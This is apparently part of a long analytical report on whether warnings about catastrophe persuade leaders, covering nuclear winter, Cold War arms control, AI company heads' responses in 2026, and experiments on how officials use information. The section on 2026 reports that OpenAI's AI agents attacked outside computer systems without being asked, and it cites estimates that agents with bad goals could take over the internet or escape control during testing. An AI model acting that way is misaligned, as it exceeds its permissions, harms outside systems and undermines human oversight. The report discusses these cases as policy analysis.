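The CIA also violated Nixon's order by keeping a small supply of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee discovered in 1975. Even a fully persuaded president may not control everyone who works for him. The breach was tiny compared with the Soviet programme, but inspectors might have caught both.

The United States still had little reason to regret its decision. It had kept its nuclear weapons, and building germ weapons would not have protected Americans from Soviet ones.

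### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a study of how nuclear war would affect the climate. Burning cities would produce huge quantities of black smoke, which would absorb sunlight high in the atmosphere, heating the air there and leaving the ground cold and dark. The smoke could last for months because it would rise above most of the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. Crops would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

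The prospect of nuclear winter gave even a successful attacker a reason to hold back. If one superpower destroyed all the other's missiles before they could launch, it would escape retaliation, but the smoke from its attack could still ruin its own harvest. Sagan put the threshold for nuclear winter between 500 and 2,000 warheads, far fewer than either superpower had.

The study's main scenario involved 10,400 weapons with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. They would put 225 million tons of smoke into the atmosphere, cut sunlight over the northern middle latitudes by more than 95% for over a week, and keep temperatures below freezing for about three months. An unpublished study by Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, had reached broadly similar results in August. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) explains that Livermore's scientists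 estimated that 6,300 warheads could cool the interiors of continents by up to 30°C. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the theory but had to concede that nuclear winter was possible.

The size of the effect was very uncertain. In *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), the CIA noted that the amount of smoke could vary by a factor of ten or more. Reasonable assumptions about the particles gave clouds with an optical depth anywhere from 0.02 to 3. A cloud lets through about 98% of direct sunlight at an optical depth of 0.02 and about 5% at 3.

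Later models in the 1980s predicted milder cooling, which some scientists called "nuclear autumn". Studies since 2007 have again found severe effects on food supplies, though other researchers dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cause them. The CIA thought that even if the early work was off by a factor of ten, the cooling might still damage crops in some regions.

A government could also respond to the argument by keeping its weapons and choosing different targets, since an attack on missile bases that avoided cities would produce much less smoke. The CIA expected that if Soviet leaders ever took the theory seriously, they might move towards smaller, more accurate warheads and perhaps put more emphasis on biological weapons.

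### What changed Reagan and Gorbachev

In 1984 the CIA did not expect the theory of nuclear winter to change Soviet nuclear policy. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov said he had briefed the foreign and defence ministers about the theory. Soviet officials publicly called the danger certain, but Soviet scientists privately admitted large uncertainties, and the CIA thought their research served mainly as propaganda. It predicted that Soviet officials would demand an exceptionally high standard of proof because the theory conflicted with their military plans. People often demand more proof of conclusions they don't want to accept, but the CIA admitted that it did not know what the Soviet leaders privately thought.

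Mikhail Gorbachev took power three months later, and Velikhov became one of his advisers. In an interview in 2000, Gorbachev said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him and other people "of honor and morality". The physicist Frank von Hippel also told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the theory affected him. The theory quite plausibly influenced Gorbachev, but his recollection is flattering, and money is more prominent in notes from the time. In October 1986 he warned the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that the country was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station that April had also shown him how badly the country would cope with radiation.

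Before the nuclear winter study appeared, Reagan had already concluded that a nuclear war could not be won. In February 1982 officials prepared a briefing for him that predicted up to 80 million American losses from a Soviet attack, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. That April, more than a year before the study, he said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He made much the same point when he mentioned nuclear winter in February 1985, saying that many reputable scientists thought a war would end in no victory because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it".

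Two events in autumn 1983 may have affected Reagan more. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, so the film did not turn him against nuclear weapons themselves.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A week after it ended, Reagan wrote, without mentioning the exercise, that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to reassure them. An official American review in 1990 concluded that the danger had been serious, but the historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was close.

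The Pentagon accepted in March 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, but cited it as another reason to build missile defences. American planners still ignored smoke and dust when they chose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed their first treaty to reduce it.

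### Why some warnings worked better

When governments did hold back, they kept most of their power.

| Decision | What they gave up | What they kept | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, under water and in space | Underground tests and all their weapons | From outside the country |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons and defensive research | Nixon offered no inspections |
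| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons and defensive research | No inspections |
| Reagan and Gorbachev's treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Most of their nuclear weapons | Inspectors on each other's territory |

The 1987 INF Treaty required the largest sacrifice, especially from the Soviets, who destroyed 1,846 missiles while the Americans destroyed 846. It also depended on inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Accepting them was a further sacrifice for Gorbachev, because a closed society benefits from secrecy. Without inspections, he and Reagan could not have verified the treaty as well.

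Who gave the warning also mattered, though perhaps less than it seems. Bohr was more famous than Meselson and spoke to Churchill and Roosevelt himself, but both came to see him as a security risk. Kissinger trusted Meselson, whose advice also suited a government that already doubted the value of germ weapons. Leaders may find it easier to trust a scientist whose conclusions are convenient.

Frightening experiences don't reliably make governments more cautious. The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about a test ban, but Hiroshima, the most vivid demonstration anyone had seen, showed the Soviet and British governments that the bomb worked and that they didn't have one. In response, the Soviets sped up their bomb project and the British restarted theirs, as Zaidi and Dafoe note.

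The self-interest argument has had its greatest success in deterrence, which depends on leaders' fear of retaliation. The American war plans of 1982 listed the Soviet leadership as one of the main targets. No government has used a nuclear weapon against a country that could retaliate with one, although luck helped during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. But leaders who were afraid to use the bomb kept building it, because a bomb in storage gave them power without killing them. AI developers would have no similarly safe stage if a sufficiently capable AI could escape control during development or testing.

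## How AI company leaders have responded to the argument

Before they had an AI company to protect, several heads of frontier companies heard that AI could kill everyone, some of them from the people who argued it most forcefully. Most of them believed it but built the technology anyway. In autumn 2026 they began asking governments to slow all the companies down.

### Believers who became developers

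Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already considered AI the greatest danger of the century. Yudkowsky, who was trying to warn people about that danger, helped introduce Hassabis and Legg to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers.

Hassabis alarmed Musk when the two met in 2012. Musk said that a colony on Mars would give humanity a refuge if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis answered that a superintelligence could follow people there. This was a direct form of the self-interest argument, because it implied that Musk's refuge might not be safe. Musk warned about AI in public for more than a decade afterward. He also invested in DeepMind, later saying he had done so to keep an eye on the company, and in 2015 he co-founded a competitor, OpenAI.

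One of Musk's partners was Altman, who had written that February that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May, Altman emailed Musk that almost nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. They announced OpenAI in December. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* that they had told both men the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger.

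Before Amodei joined OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares also advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. He carried on, and in 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. He announced his own company, xAI, that July.

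These founders accepted that a catastrophe was possible and would affect them too, but they doubted that staying out of the race would make it less likely. Altman expected Google to build the technology regardless. Amodei thought a careful company could make everyone safer than they would be without it. Nobody can check this, because we can't observe the industry without Anthropic. But each founder who distrusted the existing developers responded by starting another company, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely.

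DeepMind's founders tried to restrict whoever bought their company by demanding an independent ethics board to oversee any AGI DeepMind built. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, balked at this, according to a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that Lovely reprints in his newsletter, Obsolete. Google agreed and bought DeepMind in 2014, but the board reportedly met only once.

### Executives who dismiss the danger

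Lovely has also collected statements about extinction from the heads of the largest technology companies, most of whom play down the risk. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train large models, told a reporter in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it.

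Zuckerberg argued that people built planes first and took care of flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built a plane if they had put safety first. The comparison works for accidents that people can investigate afterwards, but it doesn't address the fear that a single AI accident could kill everyone.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was less dismissive. In February 2023 he agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem", and said the solution was to make sure it never ran away, and to start with uses where people were clearly in charge. Four months later he said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving quickly, because it could bring abundance to eight billion people.

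Lovely noted in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024) that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to have explicitly called AI an existential risk. The executives who worried most had generally formed their views before AI made them rich. Zuckerberg and Bezos already ran enormous businesses when they first faced the question. Zuckerberg also had a reason to want less talk of danger. Metz writes that he invited Musk to dinner in 2014 partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think Facebook's AI work was harmful.

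The executives who had worried about the risk became more optimistic as their companies grew. In January 2023 Altman described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us". He did not mention extinction when he testified to senators that May, and in November he said he didn't think everyone would die. His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* named only one specific risk, changes in employment. Amodei, who in 2023 had put the chance of a civilizational catastrophe at 10–25%, said in November 2024 that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

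Lovely attributes the change mostly to new pressures from investors, lawyers and regulators, and thinks fear of regulation mattered most. Google, OpenAI and Meta had all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. He acknowledges that the executives' views may really have changed as they watched AI develop. Current models mostly did what people asked, which could reassure someone who had expected trouble sooner, though Lovely thinks this is weak evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

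### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had made an unusually clear promise to pause development if its technology became too dangerous. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

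On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of the policy without that commitment. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The same reasoning applies in the two-company game, where a company that holds back while its rival races gives up the prize and removes very little danger.

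A week earlier, Amodei had admitted that his company struggled to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he and Hassabis had both suggested that no company could slow down alone unless governments stepped in. One of Anthropic's board members defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens, and a promise to pause is useful because a company can likewise expect to want to keep going.

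In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises could be relied on. The pledge was never strictly binding, because Anthropic could rewrite it. The company kept it until rivals were close enough that keeping it would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage.

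Anthropic then began asking for a pause that would cover its rivals too. It proposed that leading laboratories slow down or stop training together so that safety research could catch up, according to a report from Fudan University. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at about the same time. It filed a draft with the US stock market regulator in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

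### Nine hours in September

That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed a July letter in which their employees asked for the means to slow down.

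In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that AI threatened humanity. A few days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in AI capabilities, which he distinguished from halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its employees.
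2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as inspectors can verify them.

He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately and without conditions.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington and that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Such quick agreement could help create the common knowledge that rivals need before they hold back, but the three leaders gave up nothing by endorsing the essay.

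Altman did go further on two points. He said OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, and in an interview released the same day he said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a listing can be a real sacrifice, since it keeps a company from raising money on the stock market and makes it harder for employees and early investors to sell their shares. But it is weak evidence of restraint in building AI, because private companies can still raise money from large investors, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it raised about $40 billion. OpenAI may also have expected to sell shares at a better price later.

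The companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, and in October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices.

### Anthropic's listing and the November proposals

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing, filing publicly on 26 October and joining the Nasdaq exchange in November. Shareholders can usually replace a listed company's managers, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's filing gave the public almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else.

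This matters for the premise that a leader must be free to act. Someone in Amodei's position cannot easily blame shareholders for a decision to race, because shareholders have little power to overrule him. They can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for the company to raise money and would reduce the value of employees' equity.

Amodei published the second part of his essay on 30 November. He proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five main elements that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out:

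- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Governments or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successor until a waiting period had passed.
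- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

Amodei suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presented the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

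Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if Anthropic needed six more generations of models to reach a system it could no longer stop, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that system by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Even 84 days is a generous estimate, because it assumes no progress during the waits, when Anthropic could still use its older models for the same research.

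Anthropic made a larger sacrifice by delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others following, and stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it had better protection against misuse. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

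Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem to mind. One morning's price is weak evidence by itself, but a slowdown that raised the company's value would not be much of a sacrifice for its owners.

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep people in control of AI, and Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without a new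 law.

| Step in 2026 | Grade | What it cost, and who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Retreat from a voluntary commitment | The pledge had cost little until rivals caught up |
| OpenAI pauses training after the summer's incident | Costly action | Some training time, after a breach had forced its hand |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse pacing, September | Statement | Nothing |
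| OpenAI postpones its listing, September | Possibly a costly action | Access to public markets for a while; OpenAI can list later |
| Anthropic admits evaluators, from September | Costly action, but a small one | Some secrecy; Anthropic can withdraw their access |
| Anthropic delays training by six weeks, November | Costly action | Perhaps half of a three-month lead |
| Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait, November | Costly action, but a small one | At most two weeks per model; Anthropic calls it an experiment |
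| Amodei and OpenAI propose binding limits, November | Statement | Nothing until a government acts |

None of these steps is a binding commitment. Those that changed spending or release dates count against the strictest form of the class-interest model, which predicts that leaders will agree with the argument but change neither. But the delays are short, and several followed a security breach, a public resignation and a political outcry, so they are not clear examples of leaders responding to an argument.

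### What Amodei says changed his mind

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building new ones. The second was that the incident with OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similarly bad goals could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

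Both reasons concern new evidence. The liberal-market model predicts that leaders will respond to evidence in this way, but it also predicts that their response will be in proportion to the danger. A two-week wait is hard to reconcile with a possible takeover of the internet within a year. Amodei would answer that he asked for much more than this, and that Anthropic could not safely do it alone.

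He also wrote that a pause in 2023, which he had not supported, would have made little sense because developers would not have known how to use the time. The models of the day could not act coherently on their own or deceive people very well, so he compared studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that current models provide plenty of useful evidence about what can go wrong.

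Bostrom's analysis of when to launch superintelligence partly supports this, since he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test a system close to the dangerous one. But besides giving researchers more time, a pause in 2023 could have given governments a chance to set up inspections and write treaties before so much money depended on continuing development. Waiting until models are dangerous enough to be informative also means negotiating when the race is most intense, which is when Tan expects agreements to be most fragile.

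The argument was also convenient for Anthropic. In 2023 it was a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI, and a pause would have kept it in second place or lower. By September 2026 it was winning, according to the media scholar Dave Karpf. A general slowdown would now protect its position. Amodei's reasoning may still be right, but anyone considering only Anthropic's interests would have predicted the same response.

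### How far China's progress limits a slowdown

Amodei proposes far less than a halt. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

He would limit any slowdown to the length of the American lead over China. If democratic countries slow down by more than their lead, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them and seriously endanger national security. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

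This is in tension with his own case for slowing down. He writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But using up a 12-month lead entirely would provide only one extra year, and a six-month lead would provide half that. On these figures, the slowdown he thinks would help most requires either China's agreement or a larger lead. He supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could make the lead larger but might also make agreement harder.

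ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the agreements he hopes for. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have both sides test models before release. The hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

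Critics question whether the lead is as important as he claims. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. Anthropic has partly answered this by arguing that whoever leads in AI can shape the rules and norms for everyone else, and that democracies should be the ones to do so.

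Slowing down might also shrink the lead less than Amodei fears. *America First* suggests that foreign developers may depend partly on copying capabilities that American models have publicly shown. If so, American companies that released new capabilities more slowly could also slow their followers. *America First* calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. Until somebody does that, the China limit rests on the assumption that the speed of American companies does not affect the speed of their rivals.

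### Whether fear for their own lives played a part

The leaders said very little in 2026 about their own survival. Amodei's September essay dwells on attacks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would hurt his business but not necessarily threaten his life. He writes about himself only to explain why AI's benefits matter to him. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

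Those experiences give Amodei a personal reason to hurry. In the earlier calculations, the prospect of a longer life also did more than money to raise the risk that a selfish person would accept. To persuade him, a warning that AI could kill him would therefore have to outweigh a reason to build it that he has felt for most of his career.

The most direct appeal to survival came from an employee, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who compared rapid AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Executives may share this fear but leave it out of their essays because a billionaire asking for new laws to save his own life would probably sound strange.

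The timing also suggests that the self-interest argument was not the main influence on these leaders. They had known for a decade or more that AI might kill its makers. By September 2026 the argument had changed little, but the speed of progress and the politics had changed. At most, their old belief made them readier to treat new evidence as a warning. Huang, who had compared AI to a microwave, saw the same news but dissented from the September agreement, according to Parekh. He also sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, so his business may explain his reaction as much as his beliefs do.

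Parekh lists Nadella among those who agreed within hours. Events may have persuaded Nadella, who had not been worried in 2023, but Microsoft may equally have seen little advantage in being the large company that refused.

Leaders can also fear losing power without fearing death. OpenAI's November statement warned that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might be beyond its makers' control. This warning might persuade an executive who expects to survive, because the owner of a system nobody can control would have no more say than anyone else. Unlike the fear of extinction, the fear of losing power gives leaders a reason to limit AI's capabilities even if they fully trust their safety research. But it also gives them a reason to build the most capable AI they can still control.

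### Fear of a crackdown

Berkowitz suggested in September that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. With the midterm elections 51 days away, some members of Congress were asking for the House to stay in session and act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. A company facing these proposals could easily prefer outside evaluators and a mild limit on the pace of AI development.

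This explanation fits the sudden agreement in September better than it fits the details of Amodei's November plan. Companies that fear regulation usually want a single weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws. Amodei asked for a federal law that would be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and would leave states free to go further in most areas. He also asked for officials to have the power to block training. But Democrats were about to take control of Congress, so he may have expected such rules anyway and hoped to influence them.

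The companies' warnings did not make them popular in Washington. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, who were becoming "a monumental political liability".

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would burden the many small companies that adapt models for particular customers. In September he had called the alarm about AI a political ploy and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for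 major players*).

Sacks's complaint has some basis in the history of regulation. Large textile mills may have supported the 1833 Factory Act because it hurt small ones. But Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of the small companies Sacks describes would be exempt. It would more likely hurt wealthy challengers just behind the leaders. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Regulating those models would address that worry but make Sacks's complaint much stronger.

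Giving regulators the power to block training would also affect the leading company first. An incumbent that wanted only to keep competitors out would therefore probably not ask for it, unless it expected regulators to be lenient.

In September, Sacks proposed his own test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic's six-week delay partly meets this test, but the company asked the law to impose a wait at least four times as long. Both results also have an innocent explanation, because in an assurance game a company that sincerely wants everyone to hold back may still be unwilling to do so alone.

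Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a more ordinary commercial motive for supporting pacing. Spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch, so a company might welcome a respectable reason to spend less. If that is right, supporters of pacing are sacrificing less than it appears.

### Risk talk as an industry strategy

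Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the talk of extinction is itself the tactic. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he says, draw attention to enormous future dangers. In his view, this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can manage the technology.

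He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated a warning about extinction that AI company heads had signed, then praised the voluntary rules the industry had designed in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

Politicians may well have used the warnings in this way, but there is little evidence that companies planned it. Altman and Musk were warning about extinction before OpenAI had a product or regulators to distract. Lovely adds that if such talk served the industry, its richest companies should have joined in, but most of them played down the danger. An employee at one of the leading companies told him that, in private, the founders' fear was usually "quite a genuine concern". The strategy would also have been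 odd by late 2026, when the same executives were asking for laws that would let officials stop their work.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to asking whether executives profit from talking about danger. The answer can help us decide how far to trust the executives, but not whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. People with no stake in AI companies were giving the same warning years earlier. This is a good answer to anyone who treats an executive's bad motives as proof that AI is safe. It doesn't address Kayser-Bril's other doubt, which is whether those executives can be trusted to act on the danger.

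### Sincere but still in charge

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects to his plan. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf mainly criticizes the promise of embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors can do their job because a government sends them and can impose large fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation would sit beside employees who earn several times as much. If Anthropic's backers matched those salaries, the evaluators would depend on the company's money, and if nobody did, the best of them would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He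 also cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Two later developments weaken some of this criticism. In November METR publicly reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, the kind of information that worried outsiders needed. Amodei also asked for a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company, so he evidently did not want the industry to regulate itself. Karpf's point about money and dependence still applies to the voluntary scheme, and would apply to a mandatory one if companies could choose their own evaluators.

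Others objected to the company as a whole. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the pledge dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to superintelligence. According to the center, more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

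The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had very different reasons for signing. The charge of inconsistency is fair as a description. Amodei acknowledges the tension between leading the field and speeding it up, and writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. His November measures came 12 days after the statement, too soon to tell whether it had influenced them.

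Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, has argued against the proposal that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have defended it. They disagree largely about whether a company that stopped would inspire others to do the same or just drop out of the race.

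Anthropic's plan will soon provide some evidence of how much delay the company will accept. The company is due to begin training its next model in January 2027, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

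## How governments and legislators have responded to the argument

Several company heads say that only governments can slow everyone down at once, so the self-interest argument also has to persuade politicians. Politicians usually have less money at stake in AI than executives do, but they have elections to win and party leaders to satisfy. The experiments below, run by political scientists, tested how officials respond to new information. None of them told officials that their own lives were in danger, but they show how far a briefing can change what an official does.

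### Experiments on mayors and legislators

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with local officials in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up tickets in a prize draw to learn what a real study had found, and on average they were willing to give up about $36 worth. Officials who saw a result moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it. They gave disappointing results about as much weight as encouraging ones, which is some evidence against the fear that leaders believe only what suits them. But about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates at all, and the results didn't threaten anybody's income or position.

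The second experiment measured what officials did. In 2016, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute talk on research into tax reminder letters. About 38% attended. When interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later, 31.7% of those in the comparison group were using reminders. A mayor's attendance raised the town's chance of using them by about 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, each invitation raised the chance by only about four points.

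The desire for re-election does not seem to explain the result. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, and those in their last term attended the talk and adopted the letters about as often as the others. But they made up only about 16% of the sample, too few for a precise comparison, and they could still run for other offices. The policy was also very easy to accept, since the letters were cheap and brought in money. A limit on AI development would have powerful opponents and might reduce tax revenue.

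Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested whether legislators respond to information that bears directly on their re-election. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008, then sent each district's results to a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators. The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. An earlier reanalysis by Coppock had suggested that the information also spread between like-minded colleagues, which nearly doubled its estimated effect, but he withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2016) after finding an error in his code.

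Other legislators showed little interest in the same kind of information. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on a website. Only 11% did so in the first study and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. Butler and Nickerson may have had more effect because they gave legislators a result about an upcoming vote, rather than an invitation to browse.

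These experiments separate a legislator's wish to keep the seat from agreement with the voters, two motives that a warning about AI can easily combine. A legislator who votes with the district after reading a poll may care only about keeping the seat. So a poll showing that constituents fear AI might change a vote even if a briefing on extinction would not. The reverse could also happen if a legislator privately accepts the danger but represents a district that wants the jobs from a new data centre.

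*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on AI policy, in which the researchers worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Compared with a message about the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. An ethical message about AI did as well as one about economic and technological competition. But engagement meant clicking on links and signing up for or attending an online seminar, which take much less commitment than voting for a law.

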